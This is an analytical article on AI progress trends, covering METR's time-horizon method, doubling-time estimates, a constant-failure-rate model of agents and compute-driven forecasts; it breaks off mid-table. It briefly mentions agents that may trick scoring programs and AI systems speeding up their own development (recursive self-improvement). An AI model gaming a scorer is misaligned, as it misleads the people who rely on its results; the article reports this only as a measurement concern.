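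The cost per transistor is harder to establish because contract chipmakers keep their wafer prices confidential. A 2-nanometre wafer holds 15% more transistors than one from the previous generation, so each transistor is cheaper only if the finished wafer costs less than 15% more. When density doubled between generations, the price of a wafer could almost double and each transistor would still be cheaper.

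Informed people can disagree about whether Moore's law is over because they may be referring to different trends. doc.surf's *Moore's law* records that in September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered it dead, while Intel's chief executive at the time, Pat Gelsinger, took the opposite view. Both could be right, because Huang was talking about getting more performance for the same cost and Gelsinger about the number of transistors, which he expected to reach a trillion in a single package by 2030.

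## How the AI time horizon is measured and how steady its growth is

Unlike the number of transistors on a chip, an AI system's time horizon can't be observed directly. METR infers it from how long people need for a set of tasks and how often AI systems succeed at the same tasks. Both measurements involve choices that could make the trend line look straighter or more curved.

### From human timings to a 50% point

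*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt each task with the same instructions as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. METR collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.
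2. An AI agent (a model plus software that lets it use tools) attempts each task about eight times, or six in METR's current procedure. A program scores each run, METR converts the score to success or failure, and people review runs in which the agent may have tricked the scoring program.
3. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

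If t is the human time for a task and h the model's horizon, the curve is

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where p is the probability of success and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

On the original suite, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Kwa and his co-authors found that a model's 80% horizon is typically four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, and a ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With those two numbers the formula gives these predictions:

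| Human time for the task | log₂ h − log₂ t | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.8 | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 2.3 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 67% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 25% |

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

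To get a doubling time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date.

### Doubling times since 2019

The March 2025 paper reported a doubling time of about seven months, and a later version puts it at 207 days. METR's January 2026 revision enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The long-run doubling time hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023, but the recent trend became steeper. The last row comes from Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

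| Suite and period | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite, 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Original suite, 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Original suite, since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| Enlarged suite, since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Original suite, since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| Enlarged suite, since 2024 | 89 days | not given |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | not given |

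Some of the speed-up appears even when the tasks stay the same, since the original suite gives a shorter doubling time for each later starting date. The LessWrong post *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at roughly 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

The rest comes from the January 2026 revision, in which METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53. The estimates for older models fell, while those for newer models rose.

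| Model | Original suite, minutes | Enlarged suite, minutes | 95% interval, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

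In the 29 months between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times as measured on the original suite and 5.9 times on the enlarged one. The doubling time therefore falls from 6.2 months to 4.9, even though the models are the same. METR attributes the revised estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and to a small extent to new software for running the tests. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that this is a natural result of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them.

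### Where the original tasks ran out

Locating the point where a logistic curve crosses 50% requires failures as well as successes. According to METR (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged suite still had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed attempts at five of them.

The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to measure in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives it as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling, so the measurement barely narrows down where the model falls on the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the suite was nearly saturated and that she did not take the 12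 hours literally.

METR added its notice about the 16-hour limit in May 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its page then listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity, but for about half a year it could not reliably place a new frontier model on the best-known chart of AI progress.

The November update extends the range with much longer tasks. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. He also notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This matters more than it did in 2025, because the part of the chart with the newest models is now the part with the fewest human timings. (The update's tests of judgment, on which models did worse, are a separate matter.)

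### How much of the line comes from the method

METR's procedure does not force the horizons onto a straight line, because METR fits each model's curve without using its release date and adds the dates only when it plots the points. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that tasks barely get harder for an AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but they do not dispute the exponential growth.

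Fithian and Nguyen's result does affect individual points. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, so it fits a sloping line through the flat stretch. Six AI systems, with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, fall in or near it. When Fithian and Nguyen let the curve bend, the estimates for these systems changed substantially, and some landed outside METR's 95% intervals. The bent curve also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fit.

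The two researchers' model gives each AI system an ability score based on its successes across all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores match METR's logarithmic horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons do. METR's line may therefore track general ability on the suite well, even where it is a poor measure of how long tasks take humans.

That suggests reading the straight line more literally, as a steady rise in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on a particular collection of tasks. In METR's formula, each doubling of the time horizon h adds β to the log-odds of success on every task. With a β of 0.6 and a doubling every 131 days, the odds grow about 5.3-fold a year. The best model's success rate on a task it now completes 10% of the time would reach about 37% after one year and 76% after two.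 Converting those odds into hours depends on how the time humans take relates to difficulty, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why the roughly linear relationship found so far should continue for longer tasks.

They also found that repeated runs contain less information than they seem to. METR's formula treats runs as independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. An agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the precision of a horizon depends mostly on the number of different tasks, and extra runs cannot make up for a shortage of long tasks.

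### Errors in the human timings

METR treats the length of each task as a known number, but that number typically comes from about four human attempts, and for 29% of tasks in the enlarged suite it is an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), Ofir Reich, writing on LessWrong as ErnestScribbler, carried the uncertainty in these lengths through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

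The two results differ because the scale is logarithmic. If every human time were 2.3 times too short, every horizon would be too, and the whole line would sit 1.2 doublings too low with the same slope. Kwa and his co-authors also have more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon, because an unusually hard selection of tasks lowers the horizons of all models together.

An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose METR's estimates of task length are correct up to an hour but double the true length for tasks of several hours. Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon would then be half as long as reported, while Claude Sonnet 3.7's one-hour horizon would not change. The nine months between the two models would contain 1.4 doublings instead of 2.4, making the doubling time about 70% longer. The same error has much less effect over the whole record. The horizon doubled 11.7 times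 between GPT-2's two seconds in 2019 and o3's 110 minutes, and losing one doubling lengthens the doubling time by 9%.

The long-run slope is therefore far more certain than the recent acceleration. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so their lengths are estimated. In a METR note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

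ErnestScribbler also suggests that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias the public data cannot test. Stronger people finish faster, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

Kwa defends ignoring failed attempts by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. He accepts that counting them would lengthen the measured times, and that using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about another 25%. He thinks consistency mattered most, which is a fair defence of the trend's slope but not of any particular number of hours.

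### Whether the tasks represent real work

Much of the criticism concerns what the tasks represent. The contractors METR hires start with no knowledge of the project, like new employees. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, Kwa and his co-authors found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

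Against an experienced maintainer, then, the horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter, a difference of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. Like the gap between benchmark scores and OpenAI's internal research, this is just a delay if the ratio is the same for tasks of every length. The delay would be 16 to 29 months at seven months per doubling, or 8 to 15 months at 3.6. Nobody has shown that the ratio is constant, and knowledge of a project could easily matter more in a task of several weeks than in one of ten minutes.

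Exponential growth seems to be fairly general across software tasks, but its rate can differ by a factor of two between two reasonable sets of them. Kwa et al. rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves, with no plateau on the messier one. Kwa et al. also found an exponential trend on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real open-source software, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, against 143 days on their own suite for models from 2024. They suspect that the human times for SWE-bench's easier tasks are too low, which would change the slope.

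The method doesn't work on every set of tasks, because the 50% point has a clear meaning only if models succeed less often as tasks take humans longer. That relationship is strong in METR's suite but weak in its tests of video understanding, and Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs and a model's success at them. Where the method does work outside software, horizons vary widely. The note gives horizons for mathematics similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

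The choice of tasks in the suite may also bias the trend. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two, which leaves room for selection bias. Companies can also train models directly on work that a program can score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that the speed-up may be less general than it looks. Including messier tasks in the suite doesn't solve this problem, because a program scores those too.

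### What steady growth shows about its causes

Because the line on the chart is smooth, one or two breakthroughs can't have supplied most of the progress. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3, and no single model accounts for more than a modest part of that. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that a jump to an eight-hour horizon had seemed possible given the new scale of training, but that progress had been only somewhat faster, with no very large leaps.

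Each horizon is uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. Errors partly cancel when two models are compared on the same tasks, but a jump of one doubling would still be hard to tell from noise. A dozen separate advances, each worth one doubling and spaced fairly evenly, would therefore have produced much the same chart as thousands of small improvements. Over the next few years, a long gap between advances is much more likely if progress depends on a dozen large ones than if it comes from many small ones.

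Part of the smoothness also comes from how the horizon is measured. On a single task, systems usually go from always failing to always succeeding with little in between, judging by the 83% figure. The horizon combines more than two hundred of these switches, on tasks that take from seconds to 30 hours. A steady rise shows that the tasks vary widely in difficulty and that models gradually succeed at harder ones. It would look the same whether the models improved for one reason or for many unrelated ones.

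The change in the trend's slope is more informative than its straightness. Doubling every 207 days is about 1.8 doublings a year, and doubling every 3.6 months is about 3.3. If the older causes still contribute as much as before, newer ones must supply the other 1.6, or 47% of current growth. If a single driver supplies all of that, the effective number of drivers can't exceed 1 / 0.47², or about 4.5, however many small improvements make up the rest. Alternatively, one shared driver may have sped everything up at once, or estimated human times may exaggerate the change. Many independent causes of stable size fit the change worst, because averaging would have kept their combined rate close to the old one.

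Forecasts based on the old slope already look too low. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her central forecast to 24 hours to allow for faster growth, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, or one work week. Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly half of the central figure within weeks, although the new suite makes the comparison inexact.

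The effect on longer forecasts is larger. Kwa and his co-authors extended their line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, that horizon is just over two doublings away. Models would reach it in the summer of 2027 if each doubling took 3.6 months, and in early 2028 if each took 207 days. Whether the faster rate lasts depends on what is driving it, which a chart of horizons against release dates does not show.

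## How a weak skill can hide inside a rising time horizon

An agent can fail a task by choosing a bad plan, misusing a tool or misunderstanding the task's purpose, and its time horizon counts all these failures together. If one kind of failure declines much more slowly than the others, the horizon can keep rising at close to its usual pace for a year or more before that kind starts to limit it. A simple model of failure shows roughly how.

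### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate h for every hour of work in a task, where the hours are those a skilled human would need. Cut a task of t hours into n equal pieces. If n is large, the agent fails in each piece with a probability of about ht/n, and it completes the task only if it gets through all of them:

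S(t) = (1 − ht/n)^n ≈ e^(−ht)

The 50% horizon is the length at which S(t) is one half, so

H = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.693 / h

An agent that fails at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour has a time horizon of 6.9 hours. Ord calls this horizon the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Under this model, an agent that can do a day's work can't be counted on to finish a two-day task, because a 50% chance of getting through one day's work means only a 25% chance of getting through two.

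If H is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate p is H × ln p / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, so an agent with a 20-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 17 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about three and a half years after the 50% horizon does.

This also works if failures aren't random. Suppose that tasks contain requirements the agent cannot meet, scattered at an average of h per hour of human work. The chance that a task of t hours contains none of them is again e^(−ht), but the agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. This is closer to METR's data, in which Fithian and Nguyen found that repeated runs at the same task mostly have the same outcome.

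### Failures of several kinds

If planning errors, tool errors and judgment errors occur independently, the agent has to avoid all of them, and the probabilities multiply:

e^(−h₁t) × e^(−h₂t) × e^(−h₃t) = e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃)t)

If each skill fails independently at a constant rate, the rates add, and the 50% time horizon is ln 2 divided by their sum. When one skill's failure rate stays the same while the others fall, the horizon keeps rising, but it can't exceed ln 2 divided by that one rate.

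Suppose a hypothetical agent makes three kinds of errors. Planning errors start at 0.5 an hour and halve every 3 months, tool errors start at 0.4 an hour and halve every 4 months, and judgment errors start at only 0.1 an hour but halve every 12 months. At any moment, the time horizon's doubling time is the harmonic mean of the three halving times, weighted by each kind's share of failures.

| Month | Planning errors per hour | Tool errors per hour | Judgment errors per hour | Judgment's share of failures | Horizon, hours | Doubling time, months |
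|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| 12 | 0.031 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 38% | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 75% | 20.9 | 7.7 |
| 36 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.0125 | 93% | 51.7 | 10.5 |

The doubling time approaches 12 months, the time it takes the judgment errors to halve. After the first year, a straight line from month 0 overestimates the horizon by a factor of only 1.3, well within the factor-of-two uncertainty in METR's individual estimates. A forecaster who extended the first year's average growth would predict 40 hours at month 24, about twice the actual figure, and 307 hours at month 36, about six times the actual figure.

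Breaking down the failures of every new model would reveal a slow component long before the horizon did. In a sample of 31 failed runs, one would expect about three judgment errors at month 0 and about twelve at month 12. Kwa and colleagues read a few dozen transcripts, including 31 failures by the November 2023 version of GPT-4. They found that models had improved greatly at using tools and adapting after mistakes, but still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback or the agent had to seek out relevant information.

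### How well constant rates fit the data

The constant-rate curve has one adjustable number for each model, while METR's logistic curve has two. Ord drew constant-rate curves over METR's data for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. The comparison was informal, and Ord called for a proper statistical test.

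The 80% horizons point to a mismatch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15, a ratio of 0.25 against the predicted 0.32. Kwa and colleagues' usual gap of four to six times also exceeds the three or so that a constant rate implies. Success therefore falls more gently with length than the model predicts. For people it falls more gently still. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half and at more than 20% at the 12-hour mark, where a constant rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's own figure of 6% halves the success rate for each doubling of length, when the model squares it.)

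Other data sets give mixed results. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 mathematical programming puzzles. With the puzzles grouped by difficulty, a constant-rate curve explained a median of 92% of the variation for the 22 best-covered AI configurations. Grouping makes any curve fit better, because it averages out the differences between puzzles of similar length. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three curve shapes, not including the logistic, on tasks made of long sequences of steps. The constant rate fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length.

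*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues from 23,392 runs by ten models that success falls faster with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B succeeded at 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, compared with a predicted 33%. But the ten-model average fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%. Averaging over strong and weak models explains part of that difference, but the paper's claim clearly does not hold for every model.

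Ord has since changed his mind, concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes this conclusion and shows that success-against-length curves cannot establish it. If each task had its own constant failure rate, short tasks would include many with high rates, while the successes on long tasks would come mostly from tasks with low rates. The combined curve would fall gently even though no task's rate changed. A logistic curve of METR's type is compatible with constant rates for each task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues' ratios meet that condition.

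Repeated runs give more information about whether the failure rate stays constant during a task. If it does, then even when the rate differs between tasks, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all of four runs should be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task.

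This inference assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps alone. Zhao tested this in four preregistered experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps and comparing accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time, and much of the drop came from the longer lists of material in the prompt. A long task is therefore harder than a chain of short ones, at least for these models.

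Whatever the shape of each curve, independent kinds of failure still add up, and the kind that shrinks most slowly eventually causes most of the failures. The shape affects when this happens. If judgment errors are rare in short tasks and pile up in long ones, they become the main cause of failure sooner than in the table.

### Skills the task suite leaves out

In the table, the horizon's growth eventually slows because judgment errors cause some of the measured failures. If no task in the suite required judgment, the measured horizon would be 0.8 hours at month 0, 8.5 at month 12 and 84.5 at month 24. Its doubling time would rise only from 3.4 to 3.7 months, so the trend line would barely bend. On work that does require judgment, the horizon would still be 0.7, 5.3 and 20.9 hours. The measured horizon would be 11% too high for that work at the start and about four times the horizon on that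 work after two years.

METR's original suite is exposed to this problem because it consists of work that a program can score. Most AI benchmarks share this limitation, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026. The suite does test persistence. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

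In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to test judgment directly, using tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so passing the bar cannot mean producing something they would adopt. Faisal describes the result more negatively, writing that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

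These ratings show improvement over the year, but nobody can compute a doubling time from "clearly below" and "borderline above". Forecasters need to know whether judgment is improving as fast as coding, and they can't tell from these ratings. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Horizons in other domains

Researchers can at least compare horizons between domains where a program can score the work. METR (2026) attributes the 40- to 100-fold gap in horizon between software tasks and computer tasks that depend on vision partly to models' poor image perception. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

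Time horizons in mathematics are close to those in software, but they depend on whose solving times are used to measure task length. In April 2026, the strongest configurations that Holmes and Schmitt tested had horizons of 2.5 to 4.3 hours, with a doubling time of about 75 days. They measured each puzzle's length by its five fastest solvers, so using a wider group of strong solvers would have given longer horizons.

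A horizon 100 times shorter means a failure rate 100 times higher, so a small amount of work in a weak domain can cause a large share of an agent's failures. In a ten-hour software task, an agent might spend six minutes, or 1% of the time, clicking through a graphical program. If its failure rate there is 100 times higher, those six minutes cause as many failures as the rest of the task and halve the agent's horizon for that kind of task. The effect is smaller if the agent can avoid the graphical program, for instance by typing commands.

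If the trends in other domains stay parallel to the software trend, a 40- to 100-fold gap is a delay of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or 19 to 24 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

### Automatic and holistic scoring

The scoring method can hide a weak skill even when the task requires it. A program checks the outcomes that its author thought to specify, while a person judging the whole result can also object to code that works but is unfit to use. METR found that performance dropped under this holistic scoring. How the drop affects the horizon depends on where the extra failures come from.

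If they accumulate with the length of the task, they are just another rate in the sum. They may instead be equally common at every length. Let q be the chance that a result which satisfies the program also satisfies a person. Then

S(t) = q × e^(−ht) and H = ln(2q) / h

With q at 0.8, the horizon is 32% shorter than the one measured by automatic scoring. With q at 0.6, it is 74% shorter. As long as q stays constant, in both cases the horizon doubles at the same pace as the automatic one, so the two lines run parallel. But if q is 0.5 or lower, there is no 50% horizon, however far h falls. An agent could pass the automatic check on month-long tasks and still have a person reject half its work on ten-minute tasks.

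### A delay or a separate bottleneck

Few people dispute that models do worse on open-ended work, but they disagree about whether models are improving there as fast as on checkable tasks. If they are, today's benchmark horizons will apply to real research after a delay. If not, judgment is the skill that is improving more slowly.

The best evidence for a delay is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR wrote with access to internal data. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI systems speeding up their own development.) METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.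 It observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Research at an AI company includes a lot of work that no program can score, so a severe shortage of judgment ought to have held back the speed-up.

There are reasons to discount this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up is measured on an index of benchmark scores, so it reflects progress on tasks whose results can be checked. Human researchers were also there to supply judgment. OpenAI says its systems now work as a research intern, under human direction, on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that lacks judgment can speed up a team that has it but may do much less on its own.

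On the other side, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that much more work is needed to understand them. The argument for a separate bottleneck rests on how models learn. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Judgment would then lack one of the main causes of the rise in the benchmark line, and might not keep pace with it.

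Naam gives the strongest numbers on this side, putting the leading models' benchmark-based 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own researchers' tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes. The ratio exaggerates the gap because it compares the whole frontier with one company. For matched models, Naam's ratio is 33.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail at any length, perhaps because the request was unclear or impossible. Naam addresses this objection. In the formula with q, if 19% of tasks were certain to fail, the 50% horizon would shrink by 30%, but the 80% horizon would shrink to one-eighteenth of its length.

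OpenAI's data look somewhat like this. Its agents' 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of around two hours, which is ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes, compared with four to six times on METR's suite. A model with a one-in-six chance of failure on any task, however short, plus 0.21 failures an hour, reproduces both the 46% success rate and the 12-minute horizon, though a model with two adjustable numbers will fit almost any two data points. If something like it is true, a good part of Naam's gap comes from failures unrelated to task length, and his comparison at 80% overstates how far the agents lag on long work. Naam also reports that the gap has widened since June, which is harder to explain this way unless the share of tasks the agents could not do at all grew as researchers delegated more ambitious work.

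*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's results by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. Engineers can test inference code, at least for speed and correct output, so one of the weakest skills in the data is in the field where benchmarks show the fastest progress. A forecaster who watched only for poor judgment would have missed this weakness.

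## Compute and research labour as shared drivers of AI progress

An AI company that buys more chips can train a larger model and run more experiments, some of which lead to better algorithms. If the supply of chips stopped growing, many new algorithms would arrive more slowly at the same time, even though they look like separate ideas from separate people. Averaging over many improvements cannot remove this correlation, which could be strong in AI because experiments use most of the compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest.

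### A model driven by compute alone

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned this idea into a forecast. In their model, the 50% time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. A second equation describes how fast A improves:

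dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows at a constant exponential rate, this ratio settles at a constant. A^β then grows as fast as E^λ, so algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

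If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the horizon grows at the rate

ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

where ε is the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The horizon and OpenAI's compute had both grown at steady rates for years, so Whitfill and his co-authors infer that ε is constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon.

With an estimated ε of about 0.45 and a λ/β of about 0.95, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. About half of that growth comes directly from larger training runs and half from better algorithms. The formula for the effective number of drivers gives two, although a single cause moves both.

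The model fits the record up to 2025 fairly well. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a leading company's compute grew at that rate, the model would give a doubling time of just under eight months, compared with the seven months METR measured.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If ε is constant, models with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should lie on a straight line in a log-log plot of time horizon against compute, with the same slope for every model family. Whitfill and his co-authors tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation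 within families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. At that slope, ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The points levelled off at the top, possibly in part because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the larger models got less out of their compute than they could have. Correcting for this raised the explained share to 95%. A version in which ε falls as compute grows reached 97%, but it has an extra adjustable number.

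Whitfill et al. do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and shows some sign of diminishing returns. It also tests only the link between effective compute and the horizon. It does not test whether experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress, and the model's forecasts depend on that.

### The forecast and the 2026 data

Whitfill and his co-authors projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, assuming that compute per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

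A slowdown delays later milestones more because more of the growth leading to them happens after it begins. If the growth rate halves on some date, every remaining doubling takes twice as long, so a milestone that was one year away comes one year late and one that was four years away comes four years late. Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. In the version with a falling ε, a one-week horizon comes seven years late instead of two.

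Data from 2026 can't test a slowdown that the projection puts at around 2028. They can show whether growth has held up so far, and a doubling of world capacity every seven months suggests that it has. (This figure covers all companies, and Cunningham and colleagues note that data on the compute behind individual models have been scarce since 2024.)

The horizon, however, is now growing faster than compute growth would predict. Compute would have to grow about 14-fold a year for the model to produce the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update. In November 2026, a month-long horizon was only about two doublings away, so 2033 now looks much too late for that milestone and even 2029 looks late. The model may still be a fair guide to how much a compute slowdown would delay progress, but something other than compute has sped up.

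### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and his co-authors treated experimental compute as the only input to research, partly for simplicity. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. When they added human researchers, halving the growth of compute cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But that calculation uses 1.6-fold annual growth in OpenAI's staff, and the labour supplied by AI systems that do research can grow much faster than a company can hire people.

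Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute K and labour L in a formula that economists call CES, for constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is research effort and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company raises its compute per researcher by σ%. When σ is close to 0, the scarcer input limits research effort. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is very large, the formula approaches a weighted sum of the two inputs.

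The table holds compute fixed, gives the two inputs equal weight and increases only labour.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 100× labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Labour needed for 2.5× effort |
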